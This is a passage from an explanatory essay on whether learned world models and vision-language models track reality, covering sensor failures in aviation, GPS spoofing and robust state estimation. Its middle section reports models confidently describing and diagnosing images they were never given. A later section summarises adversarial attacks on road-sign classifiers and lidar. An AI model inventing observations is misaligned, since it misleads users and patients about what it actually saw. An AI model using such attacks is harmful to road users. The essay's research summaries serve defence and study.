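Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so the researchers added noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors. It then predicted better than the interval version, but its internal representation of the force was still inaccurate.

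Whether the network's internal state captured the ellipse or the force better depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100 past positions, a simple weighted sum of the internal state gave the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. With two, it gave the force almost exactly and the ellipse only roughly. Two positions show where the planet is and how it is moving, and in Newton's theory the next position depends on nothing else. Two points are also too few to fit an ellipse, so calculating the force becomes the natural way to predict the next position.

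The network with 100 past positions, which fits ellipses, made better predictions than the other, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction error, as training does, would have kept it.

That network has true beliefs about where a planet will be next, because the planets in the data do move in ellipses, but it apparently has no accurate belief about what moves them. The difference would matter if another star passed by and the orbits stopped being ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with such a change. Their simulated worlds were also simpler than the earlier ones, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength. Finding the force in a network's internal state also doesn't show that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues had preferred to test what a model does with a new task.

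### Videos that look right

Researchers can check a model's predictions about real scenes, where there is no simulator, by filming what happens. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle. Their test, Physics-IQ, gives video models a short description and either the first three seconds of footage or a single frame, then compares the next five seconds of generated video with the real footage.

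The researchers filmed every experiment twice, because even real dominoes never fall in quite the same way. The score measures where, when and how much things move, as well as how closely the pixels match. The second real recording is set to score 100, so the maximum reflects natural variation between recordings, not human performance. The best model, a version of Google's VideoPoet that saw three seconds of video, scored 29.5. A version that saw only one frame scored 20.3, partly because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

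Some of the errors are easy to recognise. When a burning match went into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 produced a candle, which the match then lit. Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green. (Models that answer questions about images can also let expectations overrule what the camera shows.)

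Motamed and colleagues also used a language model that accepts video to pick out the generated clip from pairs of one real and one generated clip. It was right only 55.6% of the time for OpenAI's Sora, barely better than guessing. Sora's clips were the most realistic by this measure, but they had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across the eight models tested, the researchers found no significant relation between realism and physics, though with so few models they could have detected only a very strong one.

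Sora scored low partly because it often moved the camera or cut to a new shot, and the scoring treats every changed pixel as something happening in the scene. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found more problems of this kind. Of 198 descriptions, 69 were unclear or wrong, and 59 of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a turning platform. In one video, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The description didn't indicate the ball's speed, and a model generated a ball that stopped. Real balls sometimes do stop, so the original test could penalise a model for predicting a possible outcome that differed from the filmed one.

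Rädsch and colleagues corrected the descriptions, removed the stray movement and tested six newer models. Clearer instructions greatly reduced unwanted camera motion in Sora 2 and raised its score more than any other model's. Wan 2.2, which had come first on the original test, fell to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and removing the stray movement lowered its score most. The rankings on the two versions agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order. Developers had been using the original benchmark to improve their models while it was itself an inaccurate measuring instrument.

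A robot needs predictions it can act on, which neither realism nor a physics score guarantees. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, therefore tested 14 world models both on the quality of their videos and on three jobs in a simulator with two-armed robots:

- As a source of training data, a model generates videos of tasks, and the researchers measure how much a robot controller improves by learning from them.
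- As a test track, it predicts how well different controllers would do. The researchers compare its verdicts with the controllers' real success rates in the simulator.
- As a planner, it imagines how to carry out an instruction, another program converts the imagined video into movements, and the robot tries them.

Shang and colleagues found a large gap between how good a world model's videos look and how useful the model is. They also combined 16 measures of video quality into a single score, which agreed closely with the ratings of 70 people who judged 3,500 videos. If people's ratings follow video quality, and high video quality doesn't reliably go with usefulness, then watching a model's videos is probably a poor way to find out whether a robot should rely on them.

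### Would more data fix this?

The optimistic reply is that all these errors come from gaps in the data. Hansen and Wang's results support it, and so do the taxi models, which learned a much better map when trained on wandering journeys than on shortest routes. Motamed and colleagues, who are also fairly optimistic, point out that language models learned grammar just by predicting text, and that video models have learned particular physical laws from large enough sets of simulated examples.

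But some of Hansen and Wang's own figures suggest that coverage isn't the whole explanation. The number of training frames for a task predicted where the model would fail barely better than chance. The distance to the nearest training examples, a more direct measure, did better but still worse than the warning signals. Both are crude measures of coverage, so these results don't refute the coverage explanation, but they do mean that counting hours of video is a bad way to estimate how reliable a model will be.

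The orbit experiments are harder for the optimist to explain, because the model had 20 billion items of data and almost no prediction error left to remove. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found that adding data helped a network learn which positions are close together, but by less and less, while using fewer, wider intervals helped greatly. More ellipses would not have helped the model find the force, because a network that fits ellipses already predicts them correctly. A different kind of data might, such as orbits disturbed by a passing star, because fitting ellipses would then give wrong predictions.

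The critics are right that training rewards true causes no more than anything else that predicts equally well. But as the optimists point out, this matters less as the data include more situations in which the wrong causes give wrong predictions. Engineers can list and record those situations for a maze or a street map. This is much harder for a real warehouse, because they would need some idea of which wrong beliefs the model might have.

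Changing the network's design has a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues gave their network two past positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for a force. They acknowledge the second point and say that a system meant to discover unknown laws would need a way to search for them without being told what they are.

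## Do models follow their sensors when readings contradict expectations?

A wrong prediction does little harm if the next reading corrects it. If a robot's model predicts that the cold store will stay near 4 °C but somebody has left the door open, the thermometer will soon show a higher temperature. The robot then has to weigh that reading against its prediction, and it can misjudge this even when the thermometer is working properly.

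### Averaging a reading with an expectation

Expectations deserve some weight, for the same reason that one alarm from the leak detector did not make a leak likely. Suppose the robot's expectation is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σₘ, and the reading r has random errors with standard deviation σᵣ. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new bell curve with mean

μ = (m/σₘ² + r/σᵣ²) / (1/σₘ² + 1/σᵣ²).

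Statisticians call 1/σ² the precision of an estimate, so μ is the average of the expectation and the reading, weighted by precision. If the robot expects 4 °C with a standard deviation of 1, and the thermometer shows 10 °C with a standard deviation of 2, the precisions are 1 and 0.25, and

μ = (4 × 1 + 10 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 5.2 °C.

If the standard deviation of the expectation is only 0.5 °C, its precision rises to 4 and the estimate falls to about 4.4 °C. The robot then assigns a probability of about 91% to the store being below 5 °C, even though the thermometer reads 10 °C.

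When both standard deviations are right, this is the best available estimate. In a store that is at 4 °C, a thermometer this noisy shows more than 5 °C about 31% of the time, so a robot that believed every reading would often raise false alarms. With the wider expectation, only a reading above 9 °C raises the estimate above 5 °C, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

With the narrower expectation, the reading would have to exceed 21 °C. That threshold is reasonable only if the store stays that close to 4 °C even when its doors are open. A model trained only on recordings of careful staff might learn this narrow expectation and then discount the readings that matter most.

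More readings can fix this. Four readings of 10 °C in a row bring the estimate to 5.2 °C even with the narrower expectation, provided that their errors are independent and the robot combines all four. It also helps if the robot can consider that something unusual has happened, which a single bell curve around 4 °C doesn't allow. Suppose it starts with a 95% probability that the store is normal (4 °C, standard deviation 1) and a 5% probability that the door has been open (12 °C, standard deviation 3). A reading of 10 °C is about 19 times as likely if the door has been open, so the probability of an open door rises from 5% to about 51%.

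### The hollow mask

In human vision, expectations can also override information from the eyes. If you look at the inside of a mask from far enough away, it appears to bulge towards you like a normal face. *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?* explains that the illusion persists even if you know the mask is hollow and look with both eyes, although the difference between the two eyes' views shows its true shape.

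The psychologist Richard Gregory thought the cause was a lifetime of seeing faces that bulge outwards. *The turn of the dice* describes evidence for and against this. People see an upright hollow mask as bulging more often than an upside-down one, which fits Gregory's account. But most hollow moulds of other objects look solid too, so part of the cause may be a more general expectation that things bulge outwards.

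Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, reduced the depth information available to viewers. People see the mask as hollow from close up, even with one eye shut, perhaps because differences in blur show how far away its parts are. Looking through a pinhole removes most of this blur. It strengthened the illusion at least as much as closing one eye did, and the two effects added up. Precision weighting predicts this result, because the expectation should count for more as the reading becomes less reliable.

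People who experience the illusion see a face that bulges outward, but they can still believe the mask is hollow and say so when asked. The models in the next experiments gave the wrong answer.

### Five-legged dogs

Most of the evidence about AI comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models turn camera images into beliefs, and they have strong expectations from text and earlier images. They are not world models in the strict sense, because they don't predict how a scene will change.

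In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They gave 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg, and changed logos, flags, chess sets and game boards in similar ways. They also used optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They then asked models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

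Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% on the altered pictures, and only 2% on those of animals. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions raised the overall average, even though the models did no better than guessing on them. Without the illusions, the average falls to about 11%.

About 76% of all answers would have been right for the normal version, which suggests that the models were mostly recalling the usual number instead of miscounting. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on what image encoders had extracted from the animal pictures, and it was right about the legs 95% of the time. So the encoders had detected the extra leg, but the models' answers didn't reflect it.

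Counting can be hard for people too. Under time pressure, people scored between about 45% and 96% on these tasks. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses mostly small numbers, such as the number of ears on a four-eared rabbit, in its 554 pairs of normal and altered images. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of the altered images, so individuals were probably a little less accurate.

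Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy at counting in normal images and 49.5% in altered ones. The 49.5% is much better than 17%, but the tests differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest, was the most accurate on normal images (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, less than some smaller models that anyone can download. Choosing a model by its accuracy on normal images would therefore have meant choosing one of the less accurate models on altered images.

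The models did worst when something was missing. If a dog had lost a leg, they gave the usual number of legs about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly a quarter to a third of the time when something had been added. A warehouse robot might therefore be more likely to overlook a missing guard rail than an extra crate.

### Reading dials and clocks

A robot may also have to read instruments designed for human eyes. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,442 images of gauges, clocks, rulers and meters. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real photographs correctly. It got the unit right 96% of the time but the number only 31% of the time. It read digital displays much more accurately than dials.

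Many of these errors, such as confusing neighbouring marks on a scale, come from imprecise vision. Imprecise vision also gives expectations more influence over the answer. The model Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clocks, probably because clocks and watches in advertisements usually show that time.

Models' scores on reading clocks have since risen. When the ClockBench test came out, the best model read 13.3% of its clocks correctly, The Decoder reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best score at about 50%, compared with about 90% for people.

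Models still have difficulty reading instruments in photographs from real industrial sites. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,922 tasks based on photographs with dirt, glare, awkward angles and several gauges in one picture. The best of 24 models gave the right number and unit in 25.7% of cases. On oil-level gauges, many answers contained stray words from the scene, such as "STOP", instead of a level. When something hid the pointer or the scale, models often gave a definite value anyway.

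Google reports far better results for a model built for robots. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports a success rate of 86% on reading instruments, up from 23% for the previous version, and 93% when the model can zoom in, mark points on the dial and run code to work out the proportions. These are Google's own figures on its own test, and the announcement does not specify how close a reading had to be to count as correct. They can't be compared directly with the 25.7%, but they suggest that specialised training and measuring tools help a lot.

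Models also have difficulty reading moving needles. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro on videos of three simple instruments and found the models too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

If the thermometer gives no reading, the reading's precision is zero and the formula returns the expectation unchanged. A robot could reasonably report, "Probably about 4 °C, but I have no reading," but it would be wrong to report 4 °C as a measurement.

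Vision-language models often describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add to prompts, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

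Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images they had not supplied, 200 times for each of five image types. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and some were emergencies, such as a heart attack. So if a photograph of a harmless mole fails to upload, the patient may receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Many training questions can be answered from the text alone, so a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. The training data also never include a question whose image is missing, so the model doesn't learn what to do in that case. It responds as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to photograph and publish what is unusual, which would explain the bias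 towards disease.

This behaviour also makes test scores hard to interpret. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. Lucky guesses account for some of that. On questions with four options, a model that scored 80% with images would keep about 31% of its score by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which can't process images, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck can't explain.

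*Mirage Probes* (2026) identifies suspect responses by asking each question with and without the image and comparing the answers. Matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the answer it gives without the image may also be what the image shows. Testing whether the model uses the image requires one that contradicts the expected answer, as the images of altered animals do.

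### What helps?

Researchers have tried many ways to make models rely more on what images show. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cropped or enlarged views of the altered part of a picture. Their prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is normal, which made the test harder. The table shows how much several remedies raised accuracy on altered images.

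| Remedy | Models | Gain (percentage points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the background | Five models from 2025 | 21.1 | Vo and colleagues |
| Access to image tools | o4-mini | 1.9 | Vo and colleagues |
| Blurring all but the parts to count | 16 models | 4.3 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Warning that images may be altered | 16 models | 4.3 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Reasoning before answering | Four open models | 3.8 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
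| Boosting attention to the parts to count | 14 open models | 3.3 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Cropped view | GPT-5 | 4.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Enlarged view | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.8 | Sun and colleagues |

None of these remedies comes close to solving the problem. Removing the background helped most, but accuracy was only 38%. For the six open models that Sun and colleagues tested, even the better of the two views made almost no difference or lowered accuracy. Boosting attention is the closest to raising the precision of the reading in the formula. It added no information to the image, so the small gain is further evidence that models don't fully use what they have already extracted.

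Several remedies also relied on researchers knowing where to look. A robot has to work that out itself, and a model that is confident of the answer may respond without checking. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 30% of the questions. This may be why tools seem to help more with gauges than with animals. A model has a strong expectation about how many legs a dog has but not about what a pressure gauge will show, so it may be more likely to measure the gauge.

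Changing the training looks more promising, though the evidence is thin. The FlagEval Team trained a model on computer-generated instruments with random readings, so the model couldn't rely on expected values and had to follow the pointer. It improved a lot on generated images but less on real photographs. On Vo and colleagues' test, models trained specifically to count averaged 36%, about twice the score of the leading models. Showing the leading models a few examples of altered animals in the prompt didn't help.

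Newer models still fail, at least with reasoning switched off, which is how Alzahrani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both might do better with reasoning and measuring tools, but reasoning alone may not help much, since it produced only a small gain in the four open models.

For the cold store, engineers could add training recordings in which the walls are frosted but the air is warm, so that only the thermometer gives the right answer. The robot would learn to follow its thermometer when the frost suggests a different temperature, but it would then also follow a broken thermometer.

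## What happens when sensors fail or are deceived?

A broken thermometer does less harm if the robot's other readings show that it is wrong. One well-known theory of perception barely allows for errors of this kind.

### Does light specify the world?

The American psychologist James Gibson (1904–1979) argued that perception needs no inference. Light reaches your eye from the surfaces around you in a pattern that depends lawfully on their arrangement. Gibson called this pattern the ambient optic array. He thought it contained enough structure to specify the surroundings, so an animal only has to pick up that structure rather than reconstruct the world from limited clues.

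The best example comes from the psychologist David Lee, who worked out in 1976 how light can specify the time until a collision. An object of width S at a distance D fills a visual angle of about θ = S/D. If you approach it at a steady speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about θ̇ = Sv/D². Dividing one by the other gives

θ/θ̇ = D/v,

which is the time left before you hit it. If a crate fills 4° of a robot's camera view and grows by 2° per second, the robot will reach it in about two seconds. It can calculate this without any information about the crate's size or distance, or its own speed.

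But an inflating balloon can fill 4° of the visual field and grow by 2° per second without coming any closer. Camouflage and decoys exploit the same ambiguity. A moth on a tree trunk sends the eye much the same light as bare bark, and from the air an inflatable tank looks much like a real one. If two different scenes produce the same light, the light can't specify which is there. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection in 1981, arguing that perceivers can pick up only properties of the light and must infer the surroundings from those.

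Gibson's defenders, led by Michael Turvey, replied in the same year that laws connect light to surroundings within an animal's normal habitat, and that the animal can rely on these laws without reasoning from them. They also stressed that perceivers move, and the tank looks wrong from the side. The moth, too, stands out as soon as it crawls. On this view, deception mostly works on observers who look only once and from one place.

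This is a good reply about moths, and it gives engineers a useful check, which is to look again from another position. But it also weakens the theory, because light specifies the surroundings only where the right laws hold, and a perceiver can't tell from the light whether they do. People who build decoys try to make sure the laws don't hold, and they can sometimes fake what a second look would show.

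### Three speed probes in one cloud

Accidents show that several readings can be wrong at once without anyone intending to deceive. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the aircraft's three independent speed systems. Each had its own Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed was too far from the other two, they rejected it and averaged those two.

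This design works well when one probe is bad. But the aircraft flew into a cloud where ice crystals probably collected in the probes faster than the heaters could clear them, and all three speed readings dropped within about four seconds.

Separate wiring could not protect the three probes from a shared cause of failure. Suppose each probe ices up on 1 flight in 10,000. If the probes failed independently, all three would ice up together on 1 flight in a trillion. If a tenth of each probe's failures come from clouds that block all three, all three ice up together on 1 flight in 100,000, ten million times as often.

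The false readings started the accident but don't fully explain it. None of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute. BEA's simulation suggests that the aircraft's height would have changed little if the pilots had left the controls alone. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. BEA also blames gaps in training and the design of the warnings. For example, the computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no cockpit message made this clear to the pilots.

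BEA also studied 13 earlier incidents of unreliable speed readings on similar aircraft, all of which ended safely. In two of them, the autopilot came back on while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

### Two vanes, one of them ignored

The Boeing 737 MAX has a small vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed dangerously high, but it took its reading from only one vane.

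In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of factors, including a misaligned vane, poor training and weak oversight of the design. The vane read about 21 degrees too high. Like the drifted thermometer, it still responded to changes in the air, but nobody had corrected its offset. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. Less than five months later, false readings from one vane set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

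On both flights the other vane was working, so comparing the two would have revealed the fault. MCAS now compares the vanes and ignores them when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, also required an alert that tells pilots when the vanes disagree, as its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* explains.

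Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but not for a system that needs a correct angle reading at every moment.

### Sunlight that looked like missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow. A satellite signalled the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, decided the alarm was false.

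Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what had probably happened. Their account is the best available explanation, though it is not an official finding. The satellite looked for the infrared light of hot rocket exhaust. Its designers had it view the missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But that night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight into the sensor, and each new cloud that caught the light would have looked like another launch.

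The last four launch reports added very little evidence to the first, because all five came from the same satellite, which was looking at reflected sunlight each time.

According to the AI Incident Database, Petrov later said that ground radar had shown no sign of an attack. Radar is a good check on an infrared satellite because sunlight reflected off clouds doesn't affect it. Radar can also be wrong, and in 1960 an American warning radar registered the rising moon as a missile. But the moon and a sunlit cloud are unlikely to cause false alarms in both systems at once.

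However, the radar could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes of warning compared with the satellites' 30. Even in a real attack, the radar screens would have been empty for the first few minutes. Empty screens were therefore weak evidence at first, and Petrov had to rely on his belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. This belief was reasonable, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

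The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. Forden and colleagues point out that the missile fields were then always visible from two very different angles, at least one of which would be free of reflections. Gibson's defenders recommend this kind of second look, and it works here because the sun's position doesn't depend on where the satellites are.

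### False positions at sea and in the air

People who want to deceive a sensor adjust their methods, and satellite navigation is an easy target. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites, and these signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them out with noise, so the receiver gives no position and the user can tell that something is wrong. Spoofing imitates the signals to make the receiver give a false position, which the user may not notice.

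Interference with GPS has become common near several conflicts. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that aircraft lost the signal 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021, though lighter air traffic in 2021 may account for part of the rise. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of interference between January and late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023.

In an early case in June 2017, a false satellite navigation signal made at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk appear to be at an airport more than 30 km away. Their receivers agreed with one another because they all picked up the same false signal. Anyone on deck could see that the ship was at sea, but a crew is less likely to notice a smaller error, especially at night. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts suspect that interference had misled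 its crew.

A false position can set off an aircraft's warning that the ground is dangerously close, even at cruising height. Crews who hear many such warnings may start to ignore them. BEA suggests that something similar happened on the Air France flight, where brief early stall warnings may have seemed spurious and made the later, genuine ones easier to dismiss.

The usual defence against a failed or deceived sensor is to add one that works differently. An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and turns it measures. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can fake one, but its small errors accumulate to roughly a nautical mile for every hour of flight. Satellite signals can be faked, but the errors in satellite positions don't grow with time, so many aircraft use these positions to correct the inertial drift. This works very well unless the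 satellite position is false, in which case the correction can introduce the error into the inertial system that was supposed to expose it.

A receiver with several antennas can also check which direction signals come from. Real signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its imitations from one direction. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered civilian users a digital signature that shows whether a navigation message is genuine. The signature can't show that the message arrived directly from the satellite, so a delayed copy of a genuine signal can still deceive a receiver.

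### Cameras and lidar

An attacker can deceive a learned model even when the camera records the scene correctly, because the encoder can misinterpret the image. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which a person would still have recognized. A neural network that classified road signs then classified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car.

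Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues tested whether false reflections could make a driving system detect an obstacle on an empty road. They succeeded about 75% of the time, and in simulation the false obstacle made the car brake hard.

In 2021, Cao and others reported that a specially shaped object could escape detection by a camera and a lidar sensor used together. Both sensors received true signals from the object, but the models that interpreted those signals missed it in more than 90% of tests. Combining the sensors should make a system harder to fool, because false laser reflections don't affect an image and stickers hardly affect distance measurements, but this one object could exploit weaknesses in the processing of both signals.

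*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and identifies the fragility of such sensor combinations as an overlooked problem. But of the 29 attacks on vision systems in its main table, 15 altered images inside a computer, which requires access to the data, and several others took place only in a driving simulator. Researchers also often had full access to the model they attacked. The tests show that such failures are possible, but not how often a car on a public road would meet one.

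Defences include training on altered images, checking each frame against the preceding ones, and discarding physically implausible lidar points. Each makes some deceptions harder, but none prevents all deception.

### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

There is an exact answer for a simple case. Suppose that p sensors measure the same quantity without noise, and that up to q of them may show anything at all. The system has no information about which ones are false. It can be sure of recovering the true value only if

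p > 2q.

Suppose that up to two of four sensors may be false. If two show 4 °C and two show 12 °C, either pair could be the false one, and there is no way to calculate which. The same can happen whenever the number of sensors, p, is no greater than twice the number that may be false, q. When p is greater than 2q, more than q sensors are sound and show the true value. At most q sensors can agree on a false value, so any value that more than q sensors share must be true.

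Real thermometers are noisy, so suppose a sound one is always within 0.2 °C of the truth. Three thermometers in the cold store show 3.9, 4.1 and 12.0 °C. Their average is about 6.7 °C, so a robot that averaged them would wrongly report that the store was too warm. If at most one is false, it must be the third, because two sound thermometers can't differ by more than 0.4 °C. The true temperature must then be between 3.9 and 4.1 °C, so the median, 4.1, is a good estimate.

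Now suppose the store is really at 12 °C, and somebody has made two thermometers show about 4 °C. The readings are again 3.9, 4.1 and 12.0. The median is still 4.1, so the robot rejects the only true reading.

The theorem doesn't help the robot tell these cases apart, because q is an assumption about the world. Engineers have to choose it from what they know about how the thermometers fail and who could tamper with them. Five thermometers would be enough to outvote two false ones, but not to outvote three.

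Two false readings do more damage when they agree, and ice can make them agree as effectively as a saboteur can. If instead the working thermometer shows 4.0 and the other two show 12.0 and −6.0, the robot can at least infer that more than one has failed.

Detecting a fault takes fewer sensors than correcting one. If the sensors are noise-free and at least one is sound, any reading they all agree on must be true, so having more sensors (p) than faulty ones (q) is enough to detect a fault. That is why two vanes can reveal that one of them is faulty but not which one.

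### When the state changes and the sensors differ

A real robot's sensors measure different things, and the world changes between readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied this more general problem, and published the journal version in 2014. They consider linear systems, where

x(t+1) = Ax(t) and y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

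Here x(t) is a list of numbers describing the true state, and y(t) is the list of readings. The matrix A determines how the state changes, and C determines what each sensor measures. The errors e(t) can take any value, but they affect at most q sensors, and the affected sensors stay the same throughout.

Take any two different starting states, and write z for the difference between them. The readings from T moments in time are enough to recover the starting state if and only if, for every such z,

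|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q.

The superscript T − 1 is a power of A, and "supp" is the set of sensors whose true readings would differ between the two cases at a given moment. The formula counts the sensors whose true readings would differ at least once. When every sensor measures the whole state, any difference appears in all p of them, and the condition is again p > 2q.

The formula shows why counting sensors isn't enough. Suppose a store has two thermometers and a third sensor that measures only how fast the air is warming. With three sensors (p = 3) and one possible fault (q = 1), p is greater than 2q. But only the two thermometers can distinguish a store that stays at 4 °C from one that stays at 12 °C, and two sensors are not more than 2q. If one thermometer shows 4 and the other 12, the third sensor can't show which is right.

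Taking repeated readings can also help. One reading from each of three thermometers can't show how fast the air is warming, but two readings from each determine both the temperature and the rate, even if one thermometer is wrong.

Recovering the state can take a lot of computing. With 30 sensors, of which 10 may be false, there are about 30 million possible sets of false sensors. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that borrows from the mathematics of correcting errors in transmitted data. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) also handles noisy sensors, which make the problem harder because a small false reading can be mistaken for noise.

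### What a learned model adds

These results assume that engineers know A and C exactly. A learned world model approximates them, and the robot can use it to check its sensors. The robot predicts each reading and suspects the sensor if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than some threshold. If the model has learned that the store never warms by more than half a degree a minute, a jump from 4 to 12 °C in one second is probably a fault.

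A model can also connect sensors that measure different things, which helps when several sensors of the same type fail together. BEA gives the example of an A330 flying through the air at 461 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so that it covers the ground at 431 knots. If ice makes the computed airspeed drop to 182 knots, the aircraft's computers attribute the difference to the wind:

431 − 182 = 249.

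The headwind of 30 knots has apparently become a tailwind of 249 knots. Winds don't change like that within seconds, so even a crude model of the weather would reject the reading. It could do so even if all three probes had iced up identically, because the inertial system measures ground speed without them.

Boeing has built a check of this kind that uses rules written by engineers instead of a learned model. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that compare each vane with how a working vane should behave. For example, a vane should briefly swing to a high value at liftoff and return to near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane that a bird has hit may show a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. The monitors can therefore often identify the faulty vane, which a comparison of two vanes can't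 do. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and tells the pilots which vane is faulty.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in those records. This is less encouraging if they designed the monitors with those failures in mind. One engineer acknowledged that something might still get past the monitors, and pilots also have a switch to silence a false stall warning. The FAA certified the first model with the new system, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

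Checking readings against predictions can't catch a false signal that matches the predictions. If somebody feeds the robot a recording of an ordinary afternoon in the cold store, the readings will fit the model well, perhaps better than the real ones. The robot could switch the compressor on or off at random moments and see whether the temperature readings respond, since a recording won't. But a false signal that imitated the response would also pass this test.

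A slow fault can also get through, because the model learns about the present from the readings it is supposed to check. Suppose the store stays at 4 °C, but a failing thermometer reads 0.1 °C lower every minute. The robot expects a steady temperature and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 1 °C from its prediction. After each reading, it moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards what the thermometer shows. The gap between prediction and reading then levels off at

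0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 °C,

so the alarm never sounds. After an hour the thermometer reads 6 °C too low, and the robot's estimate is about 5.6 °C too low. If the thermometer had dropped by 6 °C all at once, the robot would have caught it immediately.

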